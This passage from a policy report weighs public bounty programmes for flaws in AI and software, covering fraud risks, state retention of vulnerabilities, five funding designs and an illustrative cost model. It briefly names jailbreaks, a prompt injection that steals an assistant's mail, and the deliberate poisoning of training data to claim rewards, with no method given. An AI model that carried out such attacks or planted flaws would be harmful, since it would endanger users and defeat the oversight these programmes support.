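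Rewards could also tempt people to create the flaws they report. A contributor to an open-source project could add a subtle bug and have a friend claim the bounty. Someone could poison a public training dataset and later report the resulting flaw. Private bounties carry the same risk, but a company can investigate its own staff, while a government paying for flaws in thousands of products would know little about the people who build them.

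Investigators can often check who added a faulty line of code to software and when. The programme could delay payment until they had done so, and refuse to pay for flaws in very recent changes unless the finder had no connection to the person who made them. There is no comparable record of where a model learned a behaviour, so planted data would be harder to trace. Jailbreaks are probably less likely to be planted, because so many already exist that nobody needs to create one.

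The risk of fraud is greater if the government shares the cost with the operator. Suppose each pays half of a $3,000 reward. If the operator invents a flaw and an accomplice reports it, the accomplice can return the operator's $1,500 and they can split the government's $1,500. Random audits and a cap on payments to each operator would make this fraud less attractive.

### A state that may want the flaw for itself

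A government that buys vulnerabilities can repair them or use them. According to Zrahia, if the state keeps an unknown flaw in important software secret, intelligence agencies may be able to use it against an enemy, but the country's own systems stay exposed and someone else may find it. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has criticised for its lack of transparency.

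Finders have reason to worry that, under the current plans, the government would keep flaws secret in order to use them. The Department of War helps manage Gold Eagle, and CNAS proposes that the NSA, an intelligence agency, jointly run the process for jailbreaks. These agencies have expertise that others lack, and neither plan says that the government would keep flaws for its own use. But finders can't check what happens to a serious flaw after they submit it, and suspicion alone could stop them from reporting.

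A public bounty could adopt CISA's rule that keeps reports to civilian agencies out of the equities process. It could also go further and send every valid report to the vendor within a few days of checking it. An independent body could run the programme, taking technical advice from intelligence agencies but giving them no power to delay a report. Congress could put these limits in a statute so that a later administration could not quietly drop them.

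The conflict is probably less severe for jailbreaks than for other flaws. A government that wants a model with fewer safeguards can ask the developer for one, as CAISI and AISI have done for testing. A prompt injection that steals mail from an assistant used by foreign officials would be far more valuable to spies than a jailbreak. A public bounty would need its strictest rules for such flaws.

### Five ways to arrange the money

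The strength of these objections depends on who pays for a report, who grades it and who has to fix the flaw.

| Design | Who pays | Who grades | Who must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct public payment | Taxpayers | A public agency or its contractor | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Matched funding for small operators | The operator and taxpayers | The operator, subject to audit | The operator, as a condition of the money |
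| Compulsory channel | Vendors | The vendor, perhaps with an outside appeal | The vendor, as far as the law requires |
| Clearinghouse | The leading developers, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version | The clearinghouse | Each developer decides, under pressure from an embargo and published statistics |
| State buyout | Taxpayers | The state buyer | Nobody, unless a law requires it |

Direct payment could cover the widest range of flaws, including those in products whose makers never asked for reports. It suits open-source AI tools best and leading developers' own models least.

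With matched funding, a small operator with a $5,000 budget could offer $10,000 in rewards. It would have a reason to keep rewards sensible because it would pay part of them. In return, the government could require each operator to publish a reporting channel, promise not to sue finders and fix serious flaws by a deadline. But the most careless operators probably wouldn't apply, and careful ones might use public money to replace spending they had already planned.

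A compulsory disclosure channel needs the least public money and could reach those careless operators. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require an unpaid channel for many digital products from December 2027. A stronger law could also require companies to pay for reports, and Zrahia suggests that governments could make bounties compulsory in particular industries. Reading reports would be hardest for companies with only a few engineers, so it might be fairer to require only an unpaid channel from them. Companies could also technically comply while defining the scope very narrowly or rating every report as minor. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel for disputed flaws, which would be one way to prevent that.

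A clearinghouse funded by developers can split the cost of a reward among the companies that benefit. If one jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company pays $6,000 of a $30,000 bounty. Levermore suggested a similar arrangement in 2023, in which a coordinator would pay for reports of flaws in any participating company's model and the companies might contribute to the cost.

A clearinghouse funded by AI developers would need no taxpayers' money but would depend on the companies it grades. If one developer supplied a third of the budget, its threat to leave would be hard to ignore. Companies would also be tempted to free-ride, using the shared findings while paying as little as possible. A compulsory fee would deal with both problems. Alternatively, the government could pay the clearinghouse's staff, so that its graders did not depend on the developers, and leave companies to pay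 the bounties.

A state buyout is the most ambitious design. Stefan Frei and Francisco Artes proposed a version in 2013, and in 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer suggested that the US government outbid other buyers and publish what it bought. The aim is to leave criminals and hostile states with fewer flaws to use. Zrahia adds that a government buying in secret markets has to pay very high prices, trust anonymous sellers and accept that a seller may already have sold the same flaw to someone else. He reports that illegal and grey-market buyers may pay ten or more times as much as legitimate ones.

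A buyout also works only if the supply of flaws is limited, which was a more reasonable assumption before AI models began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. Paying $100,000 for each of the 129,000 software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners reported in 2026 would cost the state $12.9 billion. Most would sell for far less, but at that volume the state would still have to buy only the most dangerous ones. With jailbreaks, it would be buying one technique after another from a supply that no one can count.

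### What a programme might cost

This budget uses invented figures to show what matters most in a public bounty. Suppose a government receives 500 valid reports in a year and pays $3,000 for each. If only 10% of reports are valid, it has to check 5,000 reports at $150 each.

rewards: 500 × $3,000 = $1.5 million

triage: 5,000 × $150 = $750,000

total: $2.25 million, before staff

Each valid report therefore costs $4,500. But finders would have disclosed some of these flaws without a reward. If they would have disclosed 40% of them, the programme produces only 300 additional reports, at $7,500 each. It pays $600,000 in rewards for the other 200 reports, which an unpaid channel would also have provided.

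For any set of inputs, the cost of an additional report is:

cost per additional report = (reward + triage cost per report ÷ share valid) ÷ (1 − share disclosed anyway)

The two shares matter a great deal, and a government would know neither of them in advance.

| Share of reports that are valid | Share disclosed anyway | Total cost | Cost per additional report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | $2.25 million | $7,500 |
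| 2% | 40% | $5.25 million | $17,500 |
| 10% | 80% | $2.25 million | $22,500 |
| 2% | 80% | $5.25 million | $52,500 |

There is a realistic danger that only a small share of reports would be valid. Levermore found that traditional bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prize money. At that rate, $1.5 million in rewards would attract 30,000 people. If each sent one report, triage would cost $4.5 million, and the cost of an additional report would rise to $20,000.

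The share of paid disclosures that would have been made without payment depends mainly on which products the government covers. It would probably be high for a famous chatbot, because finding a flaw in one brings attention even without a reward, and lower for an obscure tool that only a paid specialist would bother to examine. The government could estimate the share by opening an unpaid reporting channel for some products and a paid one for similar products, then comparing the number of serious reports.

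Hiring ten staff at $150,000 each would raise the total to $3.75 million and the cost per additional report to $12,500. Not every report would lead to a repair. If vendors fixed 80% of the additional flaws, the cost per repair would be about $15,600. If they fixed only 30%, it would be about $41,700.

Whether the programme is good value depends on a few severe cases. If three of the 300 additional reports each prevented $2 million of harm, they would save $6 million, more than the programme's $3.75 million cost. If only one did, the other 299 would have to prevent another $1.75 million of harm for the programme to break even.
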